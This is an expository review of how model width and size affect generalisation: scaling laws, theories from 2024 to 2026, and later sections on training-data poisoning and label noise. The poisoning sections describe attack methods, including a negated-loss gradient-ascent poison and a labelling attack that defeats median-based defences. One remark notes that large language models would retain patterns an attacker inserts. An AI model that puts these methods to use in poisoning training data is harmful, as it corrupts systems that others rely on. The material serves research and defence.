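L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D,

with α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. At one billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.96 for 100 million parameters and 2.79 for one billion. Extending it to ten billion parameters, beyond the sizes they trained, gives 2.75, and an infinite model would reach 2.74. To avoid this levelling off, they estimated, a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

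The loss this formula predicts can level off but never rise as N grows, because its only term in N shrinks. Anyone who fits it to a new set of models has therefore already assumed that a larger model never does worse. Kaplan and colleagues built in this assumption because they stopped each run when its test loss stopped falling, and so expected that "larger models should always perform better than smaller models". The expectation was reasonable for their data, since the equation fitted their measurements very well except on the smallest data set, which had about 20 million tokens. But they used the same 10% dropout at every size and noted that they had not optimised it.

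Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with the same computation a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens. For every amount of computation they tried, the loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation to enlarge the model, so that ten times the computation would go to a model 5.5 times as large trained on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues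 had not adjusted to the length of each run.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computation. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points more than Gopher. Gopher did worse because it had seen too little text for its size, not because its extra parameters had overfitted, so this valley is different from the classical U-curve. In their formula for the loss, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the loss still falls as the number of parameters N grows if the number of training tokens D stays the same.

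The scaling laws also describe a different situation from the image experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less text than their corpus contained, so most of the text was new to their models, and the training loss was a fair estimate of the test loss. The models did not come close to fitting every training example. Their improvement with size shows that larger models learn more from fresh text, whereas Neyshabur and colleagues claimed in 2014 that a network can improve after it has fitted every example. Both findings favour larger models, and people often cite them together, but neither confirms the other.

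### Explanations from 2024 to 2026

More recent work has mostly asked why size helps. Some of it questions whether parameter count measures complexity at all. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimated how many parameters networks effectively use on CIFAR-10, separately for training and test images, and found that bigger networks do not necessarily apply more complex functions to the test images. On this account, the U-curve was never wrong, because the larger networks beyond the peak are not more complex on test images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the related argument that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description is enough to reproduce them.

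Compressibility can also tighten the generalisation bounds that Zhang and colleagues showed to be vacuous. Under a PAC-Bayes bound, the test loss is at most the training loss plus a penalty, which is small if the compressed model is small relative to the data set. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduced a compression method that makes such bounds informative for large language models. When models of several sizes were trained for one pass over the same 2 billion tokens, the bound fell as size increased, as did the true test loss. Using the same data for every model isolates size better than the compute-optimal runs do, but it still does not isolate width. The results also show that larger models retain less information than their parameter counts suggest, but they do not explain how training causes this.

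Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, proposed a mechanism, starting with a linear network that learns a mixture of tasks. Each task requires several features, and a feature's utility is its importance within the task multiplied by the task's frequency in the data. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in both the importance of successive features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. Four of the common task's features score higher, the fourth at about 0.059, so a network learns nothing about the rare task until its width reaches 5, however much data it is trained on.

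Training dynamics add to the effect. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks overwrite what the network has just learned from a rare example. A wide network soon learns the common tasks, so their updates become weak and the network retains what it learned from the rare example until the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting the missing examples all at once. The small networks learned the task briefly and then lost it, while the large ones retained what they had learned and built on it.

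They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they answered held-out examples correctly, so they had not merely memorised. Updates from ordinary text barely affected the direction that one of the inserted tasks required in the model with 1 billion parameters, but often conflicted with it in the model with 20 million. Huang and colleagues present this as one explanation among others, and did not test the largest models or extreme frequencies. The mechanism does not require the rare pattern to be useful, so in principle it would also help a large model retain one that an attacker had inserted.

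Larger models show a similar advantage in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned four Qwen3 language models on the same mathematical data with the same settings. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across many subjects, whereas the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. However, the models already differed in ability before fine-tuning, so the result does not separate the effect of size from that of earlier training.

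As of 2026, there is strong evidence that larger language models generalise better on ordinary data. Researchers have several partial explanations that fit together, but no theorem that covers practical networks. Most of the recent measurements compare models by total size, with width, depth and earlier training varying together.

### What the results assume

The short form of the rule leaves out conditions that these results share. The theorems and the image experiments draw training and test examples from the same source. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books and Wikipedia, where the loss fell with model size in parallel with the loss on web text. But the web text used for training had not been chosen to make the models fail on these other sources.

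Some of these results allow errors in the labels, but only random ones. Mei and Montanari's noise is independent of the inputs, and Nakkiran and colleagues drew their false labels uniformly from the wrong classes. Ji and Telgarsky make the stricter assumption that the margin is positive, so their theorem does not apply if the data source can give the same input either label. They also proved that if all the labels in a training set are replaced with random ones, the margin is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, which is 0.001 for 50,000 examples.

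*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) is unusual in stating some of the rule's conditions: larger models are more likely to outperform smaller ones given enough labelled data, little label noise and early stopping. It does not list the absence of an adversary as a condition, and none of the theorems or experiments above includes an attacker who corrupts the training set. Such an attacker breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same source, because the network trains on corrupted examples and is then tested on clean ones. The attacker's errors also need not be independent of the inputs or average out as the data set grows.

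## What happens to the width curve when training data are poisoned?

Wang and colleagues studied such an attacker in two of the settings above, the theory of lazy networks and image experiments over a wide range of widths. Their theorems guarantee a low error under poisoning only for networks that are neither too narrow nor too wide. In their experiments, the accuracy of networks trained on poisoned data rose with width, levelled off and then fell. The upper limit on width comes from one pessimistic step in the proofs, and the experiments used networks that the theorems do not cover, so the two results do not confirm each other as strongly as they appear to.

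### The attacker's powers and budgets

The attacker in this model sees the whole clean training set of n examples, each labelled +1 or −1, and alters it before the learner receives it. The attacker has unlimited computing power and can take every other example into account when planning each change, but does not know the random choices that the learner makes during training.

A clean-label attacker has two budgets, the largest shift B to any one input and the total shift S across all n inputs, so S is at most nB. A label-flip attacker reverses each label at random with probability β, and so doesn't plan which labels to change.

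### Linear models tolerate corruption of order √n

Wang and colleagues began with convex problems, such as training a linear classifier, where the loss has no false minima in which training could get stuck. Stochastic gradient descent uses the data only through gradients, which determine how each example changes the weights, so an attack can affect training only by changing the gradients. For a linear model, shifting an input by δ changes its gradient by at most a constant times ‖δ‖. Flipping a label also changes the gradient, so the same analysis covers both attacks.

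Let ζ_t be the error that the attacker causes in the gradient at step t. After T steps, the average w̄ of the weights satisfies

average of F(w̄) − F(w\*) ≤ 5D(G + B′)/(2√T) + 2D(‖ζ₁‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T.

Here F is the expected loss on clean data, w\* is the best choice of weights, D limits the norm of the weights, G limits the typical size of an uncorrupted gradient, and B′ is the largest error in any one gradient. The first term shrinks as 1/√T. The second is 2D times the average corruption per step, and it shrinks at the same rate if the total corruption is of order √T. With 60,000 steps, √T is about 245, which allows an average corruption of about 0.004 per step. If the total grows in proportion to T, the second term never shrinks.

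No other training method can do much better than gradient descent in general. Wang and colleagues proved that for some problem with a single weight between −1 and 1, every method has an excess error of at least order 1/√T + (‖ζ₁‖ + … + ‖ζ_T‖)/T. The √T limit therefore comes from the problem rather than from gradient descent.

They checked the prediction by training linear classifiers on between 500 and 60,000 MNIST images. According to their poster, the attacker's total budget was S = C√n, with C between 50 and 500. The excess error was smaller with more images and with a lower C. The curves began to behave differently at a C of about 250, which is close to √n for the full training set. S is then about n, so the attacker can shift every image by one unit on average.

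### Three guarantees for networks with one hidden layer

For networks, Wang and colleagues used Ji and Telgarsky's model for clean data, which has m hidden units, fixed random signs as outgoing weights and an output divided by √m. They also kept the assumption of a positive margin γ. The incoming weights start as standard normal random numbers, and gradient descent trains them on one example at a time. Each input is a unit vector with d coordinates.

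Each theorem limits the error rate on clean examples, averaged over the networks that training passes through. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Regime | Attack | Limit on the attack | Width m | Error at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larger shifts, small total | B ≤ γ/√d | From 1/γ⁸ to n/(γ⁴S²) | 1/(γ²√n) |
| B | Small shifts, large total | B ≤ 1/√(md) | At least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
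| C | Label flips | β of order 1/m | At least 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |

Only Regime A has an explicit upper limit on width. In the other regimes, the maximum attack strength allowed falls as the network widens, so an attack of fixed strength sets a maximum width.

The shifts in Regime A are large only compared with those in Regime B. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with γ = 0.5 the limit γ/√d on each shift is about 0.018, less than 2% of the length of the image vector. Wang and colleagues describe the individual shifts as potentially large because this limit doesn't depend on the width or the number of examples.

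In Regime B, the attacker can shift every training image, so the total shift S can grow in proportion to the number of images n. For MNIST, the largest permitted shift per image is about 0.0022 at width 256 and 0.0001 at width 100,000. If the attacker can shift each image by up to B = 0.001, the maximum width is 1/(dB²), or about 1,280, where d = 784 is the number of pixels per image.

In Regime C, a limit of 1/m would allow the attacker to flip about 234 of 60,000 labels at width 256, but only six at width 10,000. The exact dependence on width is unclear, however, because the formula for β on the poster contains m but the one in the paper's theorem doesn't. The 1/m comes from a remark after the theorem. In both the paper and the poster, all three guarantees need an upper limit on width.

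The guarantees also differ in how informative they are. With n = 60,000, γ = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the error bound comes to 56% in Regime A, which is worse than random guessing between two classes, and 0.2% in Regime B. Both figures leave out a constant factor that the theorems do not specify.

### Where width enters the proof

For clean-label attacks, Wang and colleagues first show that the error rate is at most eight times the average loss on the clean examples, plus a small term. The learner never sees the clean examples, so the proof next bounds how far the loss on a clean example can exceed the loss on its poisoned copy. They then use Ji and Telgarsky's argument to show that training makes the loss on the poisoned copies small.

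Width enters through the gap between the clean and poisoned losses. A starting weight vector has d standard normal entries, so its length is about √d, and shifting an input by δ can change a unit's weighted sum by up to √d‖δ‖. If all m units change in the most harmful direction, their sum changes by m√d‖δ‖. Dividing by √m, as the network does, leaves a gap of about

√(md) × ‖δ‖.

For Regime A, averaging this gap over the training set gives √(md) × S/n. This average must not exceed the permitted error, 1/(γ²√n), so the maximum width m is n/(γ⁴S²d). The theorem's limit is the same but without the d. Wang and colleagues refer readers to a more detailed version in the appendix, so the shorter statement may account for d elsewhere. For MNIST, where d is 784, dividing by d would make the maximum width 784 times smaller.

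Regime B instead bounds the clean loss by a multiple of the poisoned loss. On every example, the clean loss times (1 − C√(md)B), where C is a constant, is at most the poisoned loss. If C√(md)B is 1/2, for instance, the clean loss is at most twice the poisoned loss. A small poisoned loss then guarantees a small clean loss even if the attacker has shifted every image, so the total S doesn't matter.

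For label flips, the proof relies on a property of the logistic loss ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the label times the network's output. Since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, the expected loss on an example whose label may have been reversed is

(1 − β)ℓ(z) + βℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + βz.

A network that is confidently right has a large z, so it incurs a large loss whenever the label is false. With β = 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.33 at z = 2 but 1.0 at z = 10. The proof therefore works only if βz stays small, so β has to shrink as the limit on the network's output grows.

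The estimate of √(md) is very pessimistic, at least when training begins. The outgoing weights are random signs, so most of the changes in the individual units cancel. At the starting weights, the slope of the output with respect to the input is typically about √(d/2), whatever the width. For MNIST that is about 20, whereas √(md) is 2,800 at width 10,000. Training could align the units and undo some of the cancellation, so this calculation does not prove that the upper limit is unnecessary. But a sharper proof might raise the limit or remove it.

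### How the permitted range of widths closes

To illustrate the trade-off in Regime A, suppose n = 60,000 and γ = 0.5, and ignore constants and logarithms. The minimum width is 1/0.5⁸ = 256. The maximum is 60,000/(0.0625 × S²) = 960,000/S², which is 9,600 when S = 10 and about 1,070 when S = 30. When S = 100 it is 96, below the minimum, so the theorem no longer covers any network.

The two limits meet when S = γ²√n, or about 61. Wang and colleagues' conference slides give this as the condition for at least one width to qualify, and the result for linear models contains the same √n. This budget is small, about 0.1% of the combined length of the images if every image has length 1. An attacker who used the largest permitted shift each time could alter about 3,400 images.

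The range also depends heavily on how hard the data are to separate. If the margin is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the minimum width rises to 65,536, and the range closes at S = 15. With S = 10, a network of width 10,000 is slightly too wide for data with a margin of 0.5 and much too narrow for data with a margin of 0.25.

These figures show how the limits move, but not where they would lie for a real network. If we restore the logarithms and keep the constants at 1 and the chance of failure at 5%, the minimum at γ = 0.5 rises to about 35,000 and the range closes near S = 640 instead of 61. The constants could matter even more, since Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for clean data requires billions of units at the same margin.

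### The inverted U in the experiments

Wang and colleagues measured the width curve using two convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, with widths from 10 to 100,000. With clean training data, test accuracy rose steadily with width in both networks. Under each of the three kinds of poisoning, accuracy on clean test images rose at first, then levelled off and eventually fell.

To make the clean-label poison, according to their poster, they trained a model on clean data and then changed the training images by gradient ascent, keeping the changes within the budget. For Regime A they limited the total change, and for Regime B the change to each image. The obvious objective for the ascent is the model's ordinary loss, but they found that this wastes much of the budget on images the model already gets wrong. They used a "negated loss" instead:

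ℓ⁻⁻(z) = −ℓ(−z) = −ln(1 + e^z).

The two losses are steep in different places. Suppose the model classifies one image correctly with z = 4 and another wrongly with z = −4. The slope of the ordinary loss is about 0.02 for the correct image and 0.98 for the wrong one, so ascent concentrates on the image the model already gets wrong. The negated loss reverses these slopes, so ascent concentrates on the image the model still gets right. Wang and colleagues report that the negated loss produced stronger attacks.

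They measured error on clean test data after training on poisoned data, rather than how much the poisoning increased that error. Beyond the plateau, a wider network was therefore a worse classifier than a narrower one trained under the same kind of attack. Performance improved steadily with width when the training data were clean, so it is unlikely that very wide networks simply failed to train.

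However, Wang and colleagues describe the curves only qualitatively. Their description doesn't show how many points of accuracy the widest networks lost, at what width the fall began, or whether a network of width 100,000 ended up worse than one of width 10. It also doesn't give the budgets used for the width curves or show how much the results varied between training runs. A small fall seen in a single run at each width would be much weaker evidence than a large, repeatable one. A learning rate that suited some widths better than others might also have contributed to the fall.

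The recipe for the poison also does not specify the width of the model used to make it. If each network was trained on poison made with a clean model of its own width, the widest networks were trained on images altered by the most accurate models. The attack could then have grown stronger with width even though its budget stayed the same. This explanation would not apply if all the networks were trained on the same poisoned images.

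The experiments are also a loose test of the theorems, which cover two classes, one hidden layer and data with a positive margin. Wang and colleagues present the inverted U's appearance outside these conditions as a strength, and it does suggest that the pattern isn't confined to the theoretical model. But outside these conditions, the theorems cannot predict where the curve should turn. The attack budgets may also have been out of range. On the full MNIST training set, even the weakest attack in the linear tests had an S of about 12,000, roughly 200 times the value at which the range in Regime A closes, although the pixels may have been scaled differently.

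### Is the upper limit on width necessary?

Wang and colleagues observed harm from excessive width but say explicitly that they did not prove it. Their limits are sufficient conditions, so the theorems guarantee an error rate for networks within them but don't cover networks outside them. They list a proof that gradient descent fails in very wide networks as an open problem. They also leave open whether the U-curve appears only with width or also as networks grow in other ways, such as depth. They mention a conjecture that robustness may require overparameterisation, and say that their results do not contradict it.

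A different proof removes the upper limit on width for label errors. In *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) studied a similar network with one hidden layer and the leaky ReLU function, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. Their model lets the chance of a false label depend on the input, so the errors might all fall near the boundary between the classes, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker reverses every label with the same probability.

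The guarantee depends on OPT, the error rate of the best linear classifier on the noisy data. For many common data distributions, the network reaches an error of order √OPT at some point in training. An OPT of 1% therefore gives an error of 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If a gap of at least γ₀ separates the classes, the limit is of order OPT/γ₀, which can be much lower. Neither limit depends on the number of hidden units, whereas Wang and colleagues' guarantee allows fewer false labels as the network widens.

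Frei and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the weights during training instead of comparing clean and poisoned losses. While the network's error is high, the weights' alignment with the best linear classifier grows, on average, in proportion to the number of steps, but their overall norm grows only as the square root of that number. The alignment can never exceed the norm, so the error cannot stay high for long. Width cancels out because the outgoing weights in a network of width m have size 1/√m, so adding units does not lengthen the steps.

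The two proofs differ in what they cover. Frei and colleagues guarantee a good network at some step of training, which may not be the last, so the learner might have to stop at the right moment. They draw the training and test labels from the same noisy source, and their attacker can't adapt to a particular training set. The number of examples they need also grows with the norm of the starting weights. Under Wang and colleagues' starting scheme that norm is about √(md), so a network 100 times as wide could need ten times as many examples. Still, within its setting, the result shows that a fixed rate of adversarial label errors need not stop a very wide network from generalising. It doesn't show that error keeps falling with width, because it too gives only an upper limit on error.

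Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, proved that a modified training method can approximately recover the true weights of a two-layer network even if an attacker distorts every label by a limited amount. The network predicts numbers rather than classes, and all its hidden units share one set of trainable weights. Widening it adds no trainable parameters, so it gains no freedom to fit the poisoned labels. This earlier guarantee therefore provides limited evidence about the effect of width.

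### A proof that size helps the attacker

The later result closest to the missing proof concerns linear models. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest training examples and P poisoned ones. The attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels of the poisoned examples.

With ordinary training and no limit on the inputs, a single poisoned example can move the solution anywhere, however large the model is. Model size therefore matters only once the learner has a defence. One defence replaces the average gradient with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the individual gradients. Every example then pulls on the median with the same force, regardless of the size of its gradient.

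Hoang showed how an attacker can still win. The attacker picks any target model, draws inputs that look exactly like the honest ones, and labels them with the target's answers. At the target, every poisoned example has zero error and therefore a gradient of zero. Together, these P examples can hold the median at zero against a combined pull of up to P from the honest ones. In a space with many dimensions, the honest gradients point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel. With high probability their combined pull is at most 13H/√D. Training that reaches the target will stay there if this is no more than P, which means

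D ≥ 169H²/P².

With 100 clean examples for each poisoned one, about 1.7 million parameters are enough. Doubling the share of poisoned examples cuts the required number to a quarter.

Wang and colleagues lacked a result like this, which shows an attacker succeeding once the model is large enough. But the theorem applies only with at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest examples, or about 150 billion for a model with 1.7 million parameters, so it describes models with far fewer parameters than examples. Hoang gives a variant for overparameterised models that requires at least 728√(H ln D) poisoned examples. With 60,000 honest examples and 60,000 parameters, that is about 590,000, almost ten times the number of honest ones. The theorem also shows only that training would stop at the target if it got there, not that it would get there.

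In this analysis, the attack works because the attacker controls the inputs and can align them. Hoang estimates that in high dimensions, flipping labels is less harmful than this attack by a factor of √D. If the same holds for networks, Regimes A and C may need separate explanations, even though Wang and colleagues observed the same shape of curve in both.

Hoang also measured error against model size in simulations with 5,000 honest examples and two other defences. Error fell as the model used more of the available inputs, then rose until the trained model was worse than an untrained one. For linear regression, two poisoned examples among 5,002 seriously damaged a defence that discards the most extreme gradient values. The best model size shrank as the number of poisoned examples increased.

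In the most relevant experiment, Hoang trained random features models on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, using the defence that discards extreme values. Poison made up at most 1% of each batch. As the number of random features increased, the loss on clean validation images followed a U-shaped curve and was very high for the largest models. This independently supports the shape that Wang and colleagues found, in a model where only width changes. But Hoang measured loss, which a few confident mistakes can raise sharply while accuracy changes little.

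The attacker in these experiments was also stronger than one who can only submit images, because Hoang inserted false gradients directly into training. This makes no difference for the linear models in the theorem, where an attacker can produce any gradient by choosing a suitable input and label. An attacker limited to real images, which then pass through bounded random features, has less freedom. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) examined this difference in neural networks by searching for training data that would imitate a chosen false gradient. The resulting poison sometimes destroyed a network's accuracy completely, but it succeeded less often than the false gradients themselves and weakened as the limits on the data tightened.

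Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally. In this extension, the dangerous size grows with the number of classes as well as with H²/P². Hoang suggests on this basis that models trained on heavily poisoned data should have no more than billions of parameters, but calls the results "far from conclusive". The argument assumes that honest gradients point in unrelated directions. Hoang doubts that this holds exactly in a network, where the gradients depend on the design and the training data.

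### Other tests of indiscriminate poisoning

No one appears to have published an attempt to replicate Wang and colleagues' width experiment. Work on indiscriminate poisoning usually compares attacks or network designs rather than widths. For example, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* also reports successful attacks on vision transformers. This shows that the method is not limited to one design, but it does not isolate the effect of size.

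*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) covers a broader range of networks. Unlearnable examples are images altered so that a network trained on them learns the added noise instead of the picture, and does badly on clean images. The paper tested several such attacks on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, ResNet18, WRN34-10, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer. These networks differ in depth, connections and basic design as well as width, so ranking them by parameter count would not give a width curve.

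The same experiments show that a poisoned network's accuracy can depend heavily on its training settings. The paper compared the final accuracy after 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.1 with the highest accuracy reached at any point under four learning rates, from 0.1 to 0.0001. Smaller learning rates and early stopping gave much higher accuracy against every attack, and more than 60% against some. Testing a network with only one training schedule can therefore greatly overstate its vulnerability to poisoning.

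## Do random label errors bend the curve too?

Wang and colleagues' label-flip attack reversed labels at random but still produced the same inverted U as their planned attacks, so ordinary labelling mistakes might be enough to make very wide networks worse. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman tested this in *The Final Ascent* (2022), published in its final version as *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2024). They found that when many labels are wrong and examples are scarce, test loss rises again at large widths after the second descent. They called this rise the final ascent.

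### Why label noise costs a wide model more

Xue and colleagues began with a random features model that has no non-linear function. Each of the n training inputs has d random coordinates, and each label is a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ². The random layer produces p features, and training uses a ridge penalty of strength λ. The risk is the squared error against the true, noiseless label, and it splits into three parts:

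risk = squared bias + clean variance + noise variance.

The squared bias falls with width. The clean variance, which comes from the random inputs and features, rises and then falls, producing the usual double descent peak. The noise variance comes from the label noise.

To get an exact formula, they let n grow much faster than d and let the noise grow with it, so that the noise-to-sample-size ratio κ = σ²d/n stays fixed. With γ = p/d for the width and λ₀ = λd/n for the penalty,

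noise variance = (κ/2) × [γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − (γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1)/√(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1)].

The formula is easier to understand one direction at a time. The random layer stretches the inputs by different amounts in different directions. If s is the squared stretch in one direction, ridge regression lets through a fraction s/(s + λ₀) of the noise there. The noise variance is κ times the average of [s/(s + λ₀)]² over all d directions. A layer with fewer than d features misses some directions entirely, so it picks up neither signal nor noise from them. Widening the layer adds the missing directions and then keeps increasing s, whose average is γ. The penalty stays the same, so it has less effect as the layer widens. With λ₀ = 0.2 and γ = 10, a typical direction contributes (10/10.2)², or 96%, of its full noise variance.

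The factor κ appears because regression averages the noise over the examples. Doubling the training set halves the noise variance.

The table gives the risk for λ₀ = 0.2, on a scale where a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

| Width ÷ inputs (γ) | Noise variance ÷ κ | Risk, κ = 0 | Risk, κ = 0.1 | Risk, κ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.542 | 0.571 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.218 | 0.268 | 0.539 |
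| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.493 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.569 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.613 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.637 |

With clean labels, a wider model always has lower risk. At κ = 0.64, risk is lowest when the hidden layer is about 1.5 times as wide as the input, and it rises by 29% as the layer widens further. At κ = 0.1, risk is lowest at about four times the input width and then rises by only 7%, which would be easy to miss in an experiment.

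With no penalty, the formula reduces to κ × min(γ, 1), so the noise variance stops growing once there are as many features as inputs. In this limit, any rise beyond that width comes from a fixed penalty losing its effect, and retuning λ for each width might prevent it. Mei and Montanari's curves probably kept falling under heavy noise because their penalty is multiplied by the number of features, so it grows with the width.

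Xue and colleagues simulated cases where n is not much larger than d. With d = 100 and λ fixed at 0.2, the final ascent appeared at n = 50, 100, 200 and 400. At n = 20, the noise variance rose and then fell, so it could not cause a final ascent.

### The ascent in trained networks

In their main experiments, Xue and colleagues trained each two-layer ReLU network on 3,000 MNIST images and each ResNet34, a 34-layer image network, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a squared-error loss, which let them measure bias and variance separately. As they raised the share of false labels, the test-loss curves changed from a steady fall or a double descent to a curve that ended in a rise. The variance curve changed from a single hump to a rise, a fall and another rise, as the theory predicts. In the ResNets trained with 60% and 80% label noise, the variance rose again beyond a width of 128 (the number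 of filters in the first block).

The noise needed for an ascent was sometimes as low as 20%, but it depended heavily on the setting.

| Network and training set | Loss | False labels | Weight decay | Final ascent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared error | 20%, random | 0.0005 | No |
| ResNet34, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared error | 20%, random | 0.001 | Yes |
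| ResNet34, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | 60%, random | 0.001 | No |
| ResNet34, 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | 60%, random | 0.001 | Yes |
| ResNet34, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | 40%, random | 0.0005 | No |
| ResNet34, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Cross-entropy | 30%, similar classes | 0.0005 | Yes |
| Two-layer, 3,000 MNIST images | Squared error | 60%, random | 0.001 | Yes |
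| Two-layer, 30,000 MNIST images | Squared error | 60%, random | 0.001 | No |

More data removed the ascent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, consistent with the formula. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 also showed an ascent that weakened with more data. The kind of error also mattered. The "similar classes" experiments relabelled trucks as automobiles and deer as horses, and swapped the labels of cats and dogs, which is closer to how people mislabel pictures. On CIFAR-100, where the false labels stayed within groups of related classes, such errors were not clearly worse than random ones.

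The loss function also seems to matter. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same weight decay, 20% label noise was enough for large networks to start doing worse under squared error, but 60% was not under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The two sets of runs differed in length, so the loss may not be the only cause. Either way, there is no single noise level at which large networks start to do worse.

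To test real label errors, Xue and colleagues used Red Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in which some images come from web searches that returned the wrong car model. Many of the web images were no longer available, which left actual error rates of about 29% and 71%. The width of the network, InceptionResNet-v2, is hard to change because of its intricate design, so they varied its density by fixing a random share of the weights at zero throughout training. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate density at both error rates. This extends the finding to real label errors, but only for the number of trainable weights, since the experiment did not vary width.

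Some of the rises in loss were small. For the full CIFAR-10 set with 30% false labels, the plotted losses range only from about 1.80 to 1.82. As with Hoang's curves, a rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a similar fall in accuracy. The experiments are good evidence that label noise can change the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that choosing the widest network would reduce accuracy much.

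Xue and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell dogs from airplanes, then multiplied together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This product sets an upper limit on how sharply the output can change. It fell with width when the labels were clean but rose with width when 40% were false. Belkin and colleagues' idea that wider networks fit their data more smoothly may therefore stop holding once there is enough noise to fit.

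### Regularisation, robust training and sparser networks

Stronger weight decay made the ascent more pronounced, even though people use it against noise. The random features model explains why. A fixed penalty suppresses noise well at moderate widths but poorly at very large ones, so it lowers the minimum of the test loss curve more than the right-hand end. The regularised networks often had lower test loss than the unregularised ones, but the benefit was smaller when they were very wide.

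Training methods designed for noisy labels had a similar effect. One of them, early-learning regularisation (ELR), discourages a network from moving away from its earlier predictions, because networks tend to fit true labels before false ones. Xue and colleagues saw no ascent without ELR on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 60% random noise, but with ELR they saw one on the full data set with only 40% noise. They also saw an ascent on CIFAR-100 with DivideMix, which discards labels that are probably wrong and treats those images as unlabelled. Xue and colleagues suggest that such methods behave like very strong regularisation, but they did not test that explanation separately.

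Removing weights at random can help a network that is too wide. In a three-layer version of the theory, keeping a fraction α of the weights (the density) is equivalent to raising the penalty from λ₀ to λ₀/α, so removing 90% of them is like making the penalty ten times as strong. The benefit went further in trained networks, where a ResNet34 with half its labels false reached a lower test loss at its best density than at its best weight decay. Across a grid of widths and densities, wide networks that kept very few of their weights had the lowest losses. A larger hidden layer is therefore not harmful in itself if something else limits the network's freedom to fit the noise.

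### Why the 2014 noise test found no rise

Neyshabur and colleagues had found that test error kept falling with width after they changed 5% of the labels. The most obvious difference is the amount of noise. If the share of false labels is used as a rough substitute for σ², their MNIST test, which used 100-pixel images, had κ = 0.05 × 100/2,000 = 0.0025. For 3,000 full-sized MNIST images with 20% noise, κ is about 0.05, or 20 times as high. In the random features model with λ₀ = 0.2, the risk rises by less than 1% after its lowest point when κ is 0.0025. An average over five training runs would probably not reveal such a small rise.

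Other differences would push the results in the same direction. The noise test used no weight decay, its true labels followed a rule that a network with a few hidden units could represent exactly, and it measured classification error instead of loss. No experiment has changed these one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. But the theory of the final ascent would predict the 2014 result for light noise, so the two findings are compatible.

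### Noisy experiments in which width did no harm

Heavy noise does not always produce an ascent. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add whole numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained on half of the possible pairs, assigned false answers to up to 80% of them, and varied the width from 17 to 4,097 units. Once a network was wide enough to fit every training answer, widening it further did not reduce accuracy on clean test pairs, and generally increased it in networks with ReLU units.

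Stronger weight decay moved the point of interpolation to larger widths. Some of the ascents above may therefore be part of the rise towards the ordinary double descent peak, in which case the strongly regularised networks might improve again if they were wider still. This can't explain the curves in which the variance had already peaked and fallen before it rose again.

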